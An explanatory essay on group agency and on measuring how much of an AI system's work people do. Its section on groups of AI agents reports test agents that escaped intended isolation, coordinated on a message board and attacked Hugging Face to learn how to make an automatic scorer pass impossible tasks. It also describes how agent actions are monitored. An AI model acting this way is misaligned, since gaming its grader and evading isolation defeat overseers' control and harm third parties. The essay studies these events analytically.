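The directors can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and letting the conclusion follow. The firm will then deliver after midnight, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If they vote only on the conclusion, the firm won't deliver after midnight, but it will have no view on whether there are enough couriers, and its next decision about couriers may be inconsistent with this one.

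The directors could also vote on the questions one at a time and let earlier votes bind later ones, but then the result depends on the order, so whoever writes the agenda can decide the outcome. If they vote on the premises first, the firm delivers at night. If they first reject night deliveries and then agree that there are enough customers, they have to conclude that there are too few couriers, which two of the three don't believe.

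List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected as these are, no voting rule that meets three conditions can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. The rule must work for any consistent views the members may hold, count all members equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Voting on the premises avoids inconsistency by treating the conclusion differently from the other questions. Letting one director decide everything also avoids it, but doesn't count the directors equally.

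A group that needs consistent views may have to depart from its members' votes. Suppose director C changes her mind about both premises and now thinks that there are enough customers but too few couriers. The directors still oppose night deliveries by two to one, but a board that votes on the premises now decides against them too. Nobody could work out the firm's view on night deliveries just from the directors' views on that question. This is List and Pettit's main reason for regarding the group as an agent in addition to its members. But they accept that the members' views on all the questions, together with the procedure, completely determine the group's views.

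A group needs more than a voting procedure to be an agent. Pettit distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. The courier firm could have all five. It can pursue its purposes in changing circumstances, and the directors who lost the vote can go along with the result. They can let a spokeswoman announce it in the firm's name, and their procedure gives her something coherent to announce. A restaurant that hears the announcement can hold the firm to it.

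*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) describes a puzzle about how a group agent begins. On this theory, people become a group agent by committing to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could make that commitment together unless they were already an agent. The puzzle isn't very troubling for a firm, because a founder can write the rules alone and each director can decide individually to follow them. It is harder to resolve for a group that nobody founded.

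### Crowd workers, firms and markets

Crowd workers can produce contradictions that none of them can notice. Suppose the museum with 10,000 old photographs asks whether each one shows a dog, whether it was taken outdoors, and whether it shows a dog outdoors. It puts each question to three different workers and accepts the majority's answer. For some photographs, the accepted answers will be yes, yes and no. No worker has seen all three answers, so nobody in the crowd can correct the contradiction.

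The museum can make the descriptions consistent by writing a program that computes the third answer from the other two. But the museum decided which answer to override, and it was the one that wanted the descriptions, while the workers wanted their ten cents. The workers' ignorance of the whole task doesn't disqualify them, since List and Pettit's three conditions don't require the parts of an agent to know what the whole is doing, just as brain cells don't. The crowd isn't an agent because, without the museum, nothing in it corrects its contradictions or gives it a goal. It is better to see the workers as part of how the museum makes decisions.

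The firm behind a courier platform is a much better candidate for a single agent. It has a board, a budget and written policies, and managers can overrule each other when their decisions conflict. It won't always be consistent. Marketing may promise delivery in twenty minutes while operations plans for thirty. But somebody has the job of noticing this and changing the promise or the plan, just as a person who finds two appointments for the same hour moves one of them.

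Couriers carry out the firm's decisions but usually have no part in forming its views, so they aren't members in the way the directors are. This supports drawing a boundary that includes the firm and its software but not the couriers. A platform that its couriers owned and ran by vote would be different, because their votes would help determine its beliefs and aims.

A market has no procedure for settling on a common view. Traders who disagree about a government's finances don't have to reach agreement, because those who think its bonds are too expensive can sell them to those who think they are cheap. Journalists often write that the bond market wants a government to borrow less, but Pettit denies that the market is an agent. On the account he developed with List, such talk is only a summary of what many separate people do.

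### Replacing the group with one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal test for a single agent to groups. It starts from a group's behaviour instead of its procedures, and counts the group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the members, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions.

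The researcher needs two models, a detailed one with all the members and a simple one with a single agent that always chooses whatever best serves some goal. She also needs a translation between them that covers both what happens and what an experimenter can change. She makes a change in the detailed model, works out what the members do, and translates the result into the terms of the simple model. Then she translates the change into the simple model and works out what the single agent would do. If the two answers agree for every change she can translate, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

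Members who share a goal can still fail this test. Suppose, adapting an abstract example from Jørgensen and colleagues, that two couriers have to meet to exchange parcels, either at the station or in the park. Meeting at the station saves their firm £1, meeting in the park saves it £2, and missing each other saves nothing. Both couriers want to save the firm as much as possible. But if both usually go to the station, neither can save the firm more by going to the park alone, so they may keep meeting at the station. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the park, so the simple model that treats the pair as one agent makes the wrong prediction. If each courier assumed that the other would respond in the best way to her choice, both would go to the park, and the pair would count as one agent.

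Two parts with different aims can also form one agent with an aim that neither part has. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor-critic design. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor chooses the action that the critic predicts will bring the most reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the program as a whole seems to.

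Suppose such a program plays a game and can make a bold or a cautious move. The bold move leads to a strong position with probability 0.9 and the cautious move with probability 0.2. The program gets a reward with probability 0.8 in a strong position and 0.1 in a weak one. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for the bold move and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for the cautious one, so the actor chooses the bold move.

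An experimenter now changes the rules so that weak positions bring the reward with probability 0.8 and strong ones with probability 0.1. Once the critic has adjusted, it predicts a 0.17 probability of reward for the bold move and 0.66 for the cautious one, and the actor switches to the cautious move. A single agent that wanted the reward would have chosen the same move as the actor both before and after the change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities. Their proof explains why the whole program has a reason to influence the state of the game, although a standard method for finding incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Kenton and colleagues had already proposed that one could redraw the system with a single agent, but gave no argument for it.

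A dispatch program that retrains its travel-time predictions every night has the same structure. The predictions are the critic, and the choice of courier is the actor. If someone tampers with the predictions, the dispatcher will choose couriers based on the false ones. The simple model can't represent this, because it leaves out the part that makes the predictions.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

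Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the method on groups in which the members vote. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest having 99 and the largest 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a citizen's country pollutes by an amount *q* and the whole world by *Q*, then the outcome is worth

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

to her. She gains from her own country's pollution, though less and less as it grows, and loses from the world's. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers *a* for some or all of the citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

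In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens vote, and each country's decision depends on what the others do. The simple model has five agents, one for each country, with preferences of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. Their baseline was the prediction that an intervention changes nothing.

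They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the greatest total value to them, and payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of the levels citizens prefer. Under a random dictator, the country picks one citizen at random and chooses the level she prefers.

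| Voting method | Average error with each country as one agent | Average error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result follows almost directly from the set-up. Adding up the citizens' values gives *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *A*, *B* and *D* are the totals of *a*, *b* and *d*. A country that maximises this sum behaves exactly like one large citizen, so the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation. The result for median voting is more informative, because the set-up does not guarantee that a country that votes this way will behave like a single agent of this kind.

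A random dictator is hard to predict. Suppose a country's three citizens want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6. The median is always 2, but a random dictator will choose 1, 2 or 6 with equal probability. The best single prediction is still 2, which is off by 1, 0 or 4, or about 1.7 on average. The country does exactly what one rational person wants each time, but that person changes. The simple model did slightly worse than predicting no change, probably because the network had learned chance patterns in the random choice of dictator.

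The random dictator also shows how much this test differs from List and Pettit's. If a board drew one director by lot to answer all three questions about night deliveries, her answers would be consistent and there would be no discursive dilemma, but an outsider could not predict the board's behaviour from any stable goal. Majority voting leads the board into a contradiction, but it works well in the simulation because the countries vote on a single quantity, so no second vote can contradict the first.

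These results are weak evidence about real countries. Jørgensen and colleagues invented the citizens' preferences and describe the simulation as a proof of concept. They also don't compare the five-agent model with one that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without representing any agents. Such a model might predict pollution just as well, and the five-agent model's success would then show that the countries are predictable but not that they are agents.

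### Parts that respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if four conditions hold. First, the simple model is a correct abstraction of the detailed one. Second, every setting of the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed model. Third, the simple model preserves every distinction in the information that the supposed agent's choice directly depends on. Fourth, every part of the supposed agent follows a rule that stays the same whatever anyone changes elsewhere.

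The word "non-trivial" is necessary because even a rock counts as an agent. It has no preferences, so it does as well as it can whatever happens. A non-trivial agent has to change its way of choosing in at least some circumstances. If no part ever changes its rule, the parts together respond to the same information in the same way after any intervention, so a simple model that predicts them correctly can't contain an agent that changes its way of choosing.

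The assumption about information matters because a model that merges different situations can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a worker accepts every job that pays more than £5, and the simple model records only whether the pay is below £6. At first most jobs below £6 pay £4, and she refuses them. Later most of them pay £5.50, and she accepts them. In the simple model, she seems to have become more willing to take low-paid work, although her rule hasn't changed.

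The proposition implies that connecting a fixed pricing program to a fixed dispatch program doesn't produce a non-trivial agent, provided that its other assumptions hold. If the firm's engineers or a nightly retraining process can change the programs, the larger system that includes those engineers or that process may still be a non-trivial agent.

The assumption of fixed rules doesn't hold for paid workers. Couriers on the Finnish platform Alpha learned to time their breaks to avoid the penalty for refusing orders, and would presumably stop if the company removed the penalty. If we described this behavior as a single fixed rule covering every possible penalty, nobody would ever count as adapting.

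This only means that the proposition doesn't exclude a group of paid workers. They may each be adapting to protect their own earnings. To find out whether a firm and its couriers form one agent, an experimenter could change how they share the money. Suppose the firm cuts the fee for a delivery from £5 to £4 and keeps the extra pound. A single agent that wanted quick deliveries would carry on as before, because it would have the same amount of money in total. If couriers start refusing orders, the one-agent model has made a wrong prediction. The same model might predict quite well what happens when a bridge closes, because the firm and the couriers both want to find another route. As with a single system, the answer depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

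### The dispute over markets

Under the predictive test, a market could count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention buyers and sellers as an example of a group that people might see as a collective agent even though its members have different objectives. For example, suppose three people want to buy a used bicycle and would pay at most £100, £70 and £40, while three others each have one to sell and would accept no less than £30, £50 and £80. At a price of £60, two bicycles are sold, and the buyers and sellers together gain (100 − 30) + (70 − 50) = £90. A third sale would reduce that total by £40, because the last seller values her bicycle at £80 and the last buyer would pay only £40.

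A single agent that wanted the largest total gain would make the same two sales. Suppose the government now taxes each sale at £30. The second sale brings a gain of only £20, so it is no longer worth making, and the buyers and sellers make only one sale. The single agent would also make one if it had to pay the tax. The single-agent model correctly predicts the response to the tax, although no buyer or seller cares about the total gain.

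If each bondholder sells because the others are selling, they may all end up poorer than if they had held on. A single agent would choose the better outcome, but separate traders can get stuck in the worse one, like the couriers who keep meeting at the station.

Another argument for counting markets as agents draws on theorems about coherent choice. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. She ends up with an apple again but has lost three pence, and a trader can repeat this until she has no money left. A competitive market usually can't be exploited like this for long, because traders quickly remove such opportunities. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character representing Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, says that a system acts like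 an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. The other character would add "with respect to you", since a system that one trader can't exploit may still lose to a trader who knows more.

This argument has a further gap, because a group can resist exploitation without having a single goal. Suppose two people jointly own a portrait and must both agree to any swap. One prefers a dealer's landscape and the other prefers the portrait, so they refuse to swap, even if the dealer adds a pound. If they owned the landscape, they would also refuse to exchange it for the portrait and a pound. No dealer can drain money from them, but a single agent that made both refusals would have to prefer each picture to the other, which is impossible.

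Pettit could accept that the one-agent model predicts the sale of bicycles and still deny that the market is an agent. Under List and Pettit's conditions, a group is an agent only if it has states that function as its motivations. The goal of maximizing total gain exists only in the observer's model, and nothing in the market represents it or corrects the traders when they fall short of it. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. The dispute is partly the old one between Dennett and the realists about whether successful prediction is enough for agency.

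Whether the participants form one agent also has practical consequences. A finance minister can ask a bank for a lower interest rate in return for spending cuts, and the bank can agree and keep its word. She can't make that bargain with the bond market. She can only predict how traders will react to the cuts, and if she is wrong, nobody has broken a promise. Treating a market as an agent may therefore be reasonable for forecasting prices, but not for seeking a commitment.

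### Whether the members are enough

Some philosophers think we can explain everything groups do without group agents. Kirk Ludwig argued for this in 2007 from the meaning of ordinary sentences. "We carried the piano upstairs" can mean that each of us contributed to a single event, the moving of the piano, without implying that there was a further agent that carried it. Ludwig later extended this approach to institutions. When a spokeswoman announces a decision, her words count as the firm's because people accept her in that role.

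Michael Bratman explains acting together through individual plans that fit together, without positing a mind beyond those of the participants. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, partly through the other's intention, and each is ready to adjust to what the other does. If one wanted it all red and the other all blue, they would have to settle on a colour first. Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

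His account suits a pair of painters better than a large platform, where people who contribute to the same result may not know of one another. Crowd workers on a document in Soylent don't intend to edit it together. A reductionist can say that they aren't acting together and that the writer and the designers have arranged their separate work, which seems right.

A reductionist can also explain the firm's midnight deliveries by the directors' actions alone. Each director accepted the rule that the board would vote on the premises, voted, and now goes along with the result. Looking only at the firm could even lead to a wrong prediction, because the procedure meant to give the firm coherent views can also give a director a reason to misreport hers. Director B believes that there are enough customers but opposes night deliveries. If she knows how the others will vote, she can vote no on that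 premise, which then fails by two votes to one, and the firm won't deliver.

List and Pettit accept that the members produce everything the group does, but claim that describing the group as an agent is often the better way to understand it. A restaurant that wants to know whether the firm will deliver at one in the morning does better to read the firm's announcement than to ask its three directors, two of whom would say that it shouldn't. An insider who knows how B plans to vote, however, does better to think about B. The reductionists have shown that we can explain a firm without assuming that a new kind of mind exists, but not that we should stop predicting firms from their policies and aims.

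### Groups of AI agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) treats organised groups and AI systems as parallel cases, because both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human. A group of AI agents would combine the two. In July 2026, such a group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks. About 1,200 came to share a message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

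The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. It reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of making the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

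The group had something like shared representations, since the board stored members' findings and newcomers could build on them. For example, the agent that set up the board passed a file of its research to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then became an important coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a piece of work or telling others to hold or stop. They divided the work among themselves, and Wijk and colleagues judge that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have made the same progress alone.

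Nobody was in charge of the whole group. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board when it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. But it wasn't the main coordinator of the attack. The agents' conventions dealt mostly with who should do what, and they didn't always prevent conflicts. List and Pettit's account would also require a procedure for settling what the group as a whole believed when its members' findings disagreed, and there is no sign of one.

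In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) similarly places the group between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. He describes it as a social order that its members created and that then constrained them, because they treated its conventions and commitments as reasons for their actions. But its membership kept changing, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

The best evidence that the group had a goal of its own is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then tried to delay, and agreed after another agent reminded it of its commitment.

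These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left, and told at least one that its own score wouldn't suffer. An agent with no chance of passing its test gives up very little by helping others. Grinbaum also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately record what caused its behaviour. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol in their investigation, although it was one of the models that had taken part. According to Mother Jones, they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

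Much of the coordination might be explained without a group agent. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Hundreds of separate agents with the same problem and access to the same news might all move to the most promising project, just as a single agent would. As the two couriers show, a shared goal doesn't make them one agent. The agents did give helping their peers as a reason for joining, which is some evidence that they weren't each pursuing only their own score.

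The predictive test would require an experiment, because the July records contain only what happened. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents but haven't yet done so. In a sealed simulation, a researcher could tell some agents that the shared project could no longer improve their own scores but would still improve the others'. If the group were a single agent pursuing the group's goal, it would keep the same division of labour, whereas if each agent were mainly pursuing its own score, those that could no longer benefit would drop out.

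The researcher could also stop the coordinators while the project was still going well and see whether others took over. The runs of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity in the attack then fell sharply. By then the attack had also produced little that helped deceive the scorer, so the group may have been unable to continue without the coordinators, or its members may have had no reason to.

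## Measuring how much of the work people do

People may do all of a system's work, none of it, or some share in between, and deciding that the system is an agent doesn't establish how much they do. An AI agent that books a train ticket by itself and one that consults its owner at every step may pursue the same goal equally well, but the second leaves much more of the work to a person. On a courier platform, the software assigns every order and people deliver every meal.

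### Three scales

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that increase it in software, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the software can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if built or trained to achieve a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it looks far ahead or makes decisions that build on one another. Someone who writes a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and compile the results, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

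An AI agent booking a train scores fairly high on the first two characteristics, because the user names only the journey and the software buys the ticket. A courier platform's dispatch software has a clear objective, but its engineers have specified most of the method. It directly changes a courier's offers and pay, but it affects the meal only indirectly, because a courier must agree to carry it. Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They propose no units or thresholds, so their list can't rank two systems when each scores higher on a different characteristic.

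*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), rates agents on a single five-level scale by what the user still does. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the software for help. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant, whom the software asks for preferences and expertise. At level 4 she is an approver, who only supplies things like passwords and signs off on important actions. At level 5 she is an observer, who can read the logs or switch the software off. Developers can use the same model in a product at any level, so the level reflects a design decision rather than the model's ability.

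The train-booking agent is at level 3 if it asks whether the user minds a tight connection, and at level 4 if it asks only for approval to pay. On a courier platform, the customer orders a meal and tracks the delivery on a map, which makes her an observer, or an approver if the app asks her to accept a substitute for a dish that has sold out. On this scale, the platform is therefore at least as autonomous as the AI agent, even though a person carries the meal, because the scale counts only the involvement of the user, who is whoever made the request. Similarly, an AI agent that hires a courier without consulting its user is at level 5, even though a person makes the delivery.

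*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores a system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale adapts one for self-driving cars. At level 3 the system does most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 4 it does all tasks in certain circumstances and a person oversees it in others. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. Goal complexity depends on how well the system can divide a goal into parts and balance them, and generality depends on how many kinds of task it can do.

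Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat human labour as part of the environment. In a "mediated" environment, software can affect the physical world only through people, as a courier platform does. Working through people lowers a system's efficacy by only one level. Intermediate control over a mediated environment scores 3, the same as very limited control over a physical one. A platform that sends couriers all over a city could therefore get the same efficacy score as a machine that opens one gate.

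The table shows roughly what each scale gives for the two systems. The last row uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with tools. AI agents built on current models would probably score higher.

| Scale | Courier platform | AI agent that books a train |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Clear objective, little left open, direct impact on offers but not on meals | Much left open, direct impact on the booking, some planning |
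| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 or 5 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 4, efficacy 3 or 4, goal complexity 2 or 3, generality 1 or 2 | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 |

Zhu and Cai object to ranking autonomy on any single scale because people use "more agentic" for at least four changes that can happen separately: a stronger model, better surrounding software, a longer task, and access to a more consequential environment. A profile with several scores avoids this problem as long as nobody adds the scores up.

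All three scales mostly describe what happens after somebody has asked for something. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) focuses more on who decides that something needs doing. A program that carries out 1,000 requests without help still depends on people to decide to make each request. The share of RentAHuman tasks that software posts is an attempt to measure this first step, though it records only who submitted each task. Ferreira also distinguishes delegated agents from autonomous ones by whether somebody holds a revocable mandate over them. On his account, an assistant that nobody has corrected for a year is still a delegated agent.

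### Three measures

Scales of this kind leave a lot to judgement, and it is often more informative to count. Three quantities are useful:

- intervention rate = jobs on which people step in ÷ all jobs
- share of working time = people's hours ÷ (people's hours + software's hours)
- loss when people are removed = success rate with people − success rate without them

Suppose software handles 1,000 refund requests for a shop. Staff step in on 50 of them, and all 50 end well, but 40 of those would have failed without their help.

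| | Jobs | Successes with staff | Successes without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff step in | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Software works alone | 950 | 920 | 920 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 930 |

The intervention rate is 5 per cent. The success rate is 97 per cent with the staff and 93 per cent without them, so the loss is 4 percentage points. If each intervention takes 12 minutes and the software spends 3 minutes on each request, the staff work 10 hours and the software works 50. The staff's share of working time is then 10/60, or 17 per cent.

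The first and third measures are related. If *r* is the intervention rate, *s* the fraction of interventions that save a job and *h* the fraction that spoil one, then

loss = *r*(*s* − *h*).

Here the loss is 0.05 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.04. It can also be negative because, as Feng and colleagues mention, a user may make the result worse when the information is too complex for her to follow.

Systems B and C, like the refund software (system A), handle 1,000 jobs in 50 hours and succeed 97 per cent of the time. System B requests a person's approval on 200 jobs. Each answer takes 30 seconds, and only 10 of the answers prevent a failure. System C can't finish any job until a person types in a security code, which takes six seconds per job.

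| System | Intervention rate | Share of working time | Loss when people are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long repairs on a few jobs | 5% | 17% | 4 points |
| B: many quick confirmations | 20% | 3% | 1 point |
| C: a code for every job | 100% | 3% | 97 points |

System A has the lowest intervention rate but takes up the most working time. B and C take up equal amounts of people's time, but without people B would hardly change and C would stop. Someone deciding how many staff to employ needs to know the working time, while someone planning for a strike needs to know what the system would do without people. The intervention rate is the easiest measure to collect but probably the least informative, because it counts a six-second code and a 12-minute repair equally.

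People's share of working time depends on how fast the software runs and on whether waiting counts as work. If the refund software becomes twice as fast, it works 25 hours instead of 50, and the staff's share rises from 17 to 29 per cent although they do no more than before. If somebody has to be available for the whole 50 hours in case of trouble, counting all that time makes the share 50 per cent, even if she spends 40 of those hours waiting. A figure for working time should therefore state whether it includes waiting and supervision.

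The loss is the hardest to measure because nobody sees what would have happened without help. Comparing the jobs that staff touched with those they didn't understates the loss, because people step in on the hard cases. In the refund example, staff raised the success rate on their 50 jobs from 20 to 100 per cent. The other jobs succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time, so the comparison shows a difference of only about three points.

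The shop could get a fair estimate by withholding help at random. If it does this on 25 of the 50 jobs, about 20 should fail. With so few jobs, the true fraction that help would save could reasonably be anywhere from 64 to 96 per cent, so the loss could be between 3.2 and 4.8 points. About 20 customers would also not get their refunds, so the shop might prefer to run the experiment on copies of old requests.

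Feng and colleagues propose a similar way to determine a system's level. An evaluator first runs the software without human help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, she adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The level reflects the least human involvement it needed to pass. The refund software is at level 5 with a threshold of 90 per cent, but at 95 per cent it needs help from staff and drops to a lower level.

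The output lost when part of a system is removed doesn't measure that part's share of the credit. A delivery platform would deliver nothing without its couriers, and it might also deliver nothing without its app, at least until somebody replaced the app with a telephone line. The two losses would then add up to 200 per cent, because the platform needs both. Removing a single courier may not reduce deliveries at all if another is available.

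The measures also depend on what counts as the job. If the job is delivering a meal, people step in on every order and supply nearly all the working time. If it is choosing a courier, the platform's staff may step in on one order in several hundred. Both descriptions are accurate, and a company that advertises "fully automated dispatch" is using the second. Figures for two platforms are comparable only if they cover the same job.

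### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much its model Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so AL3, where people direct the AI closely, was still the most common level.

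*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

Using Claude as the rater could push the result up or down. Suppose Claude leads 20 per cent of the work, and the rater misjudges 10 per cent of the tasks that Claude leads and 10 per cent of those it doesn't. The index would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. But with the same error rates it would have been at least 10 per cent in February, when the reported figure was below 1 per cent. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, constant error rates can't explain most of the rise. The rater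 might still have become more likely to credit Claude as the records changed, for example if employees began to mention Claude more often. Having people rate a sample without knowing Claude's ratings would help to settle this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists AI evaluation of AI-generated work among the problems that Anthropic acknowledges, and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key figures.

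The index also has a sharp threshold between "collaborates" and "leads". A small improvement across many tasks could move a large number of them over it at once, so the rise from 1 to 26 per cent doesn't mean that people's working time fell by a quarter.

Much of the supervision is automatic too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore examined roughly one transcript in every one or two million through this review, although the employees who give agents their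 tasks also look at the results.

Anthropic published figures on working time in October. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as those employees. Taken at face value, that makes the employees' share of working time one seventh, or 14 per cent. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approval. If the employees stopped answering, many of those sessions would presumably stop too, so the employees' small share of the time understates how much the agents depend on them, much as with the security codes in system C.

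The hours count computing and tool use, not useful work, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). On some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half of the working week. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22 per cent of the sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

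The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* similarly reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck, which the company regards as a case of Amdahl's law. If review takes a fraction *f* of the original working time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole job can be at most 1/*f* times as fast, or four times as fast if review takes a quarter of the time. Claude could then write nearly all of the code while people still determined the pace.

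METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removals protected commercial secrets and kept others from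 copying the speed-up. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. This is compatible with the 26 per cent figure, since the index records who leads a task, not how much the task matters.

OpenAI's figure from September 2026 is closer to an intervention rate. The company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

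This doesn't show that OpenAI's systems need more help than Anthropic's. If an agent works for six hours and a researcher corrects it once, OpenAI's figure includes an intervention, while Anthropic's index could still count the task as AI-led. OpenAI's figure also excludes failed tasks, whether they failed because nobody stepped in or despite help. It doesn't measure how long the interventions took or how many tasks would have failed without them.

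Other measures don't require a judgement about who led. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking, among other measures, the share of research spending that goes to capital, mainly computers, rather than to staff. A laboratory that spends $3 million on computing and $1 million on salaries has a capital share of 75 per cent. An auditor could check this against the accounts, but the share also rises when chips become more expensive.

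### Human work that customers could not see

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that people were involved. In other cases, how much of the work people did became known only after outsiders obtained information from inside a company, because a purchase or a taxi ride looks much the same to a customer whether a person or a machine did the work.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase from any online shop with one tap. In April 2025, US federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the indictment, he told investors that the app used AI to make purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. They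 have to prove this in court. If the allegations are true, both the intervention rate and the loss without people were close to 100 per cent.

Customers had little chance of discovering this, since their parcels arrived either way. The technology publication The Information reported in 2022 on Nate's reliance on manual work. The prosecutors' figure concerned the company's internal operations, which outsiders couldn't see. An investor could have asked for the processing records of a random hundred purchases, or for a demonstration while the call centre was closed.

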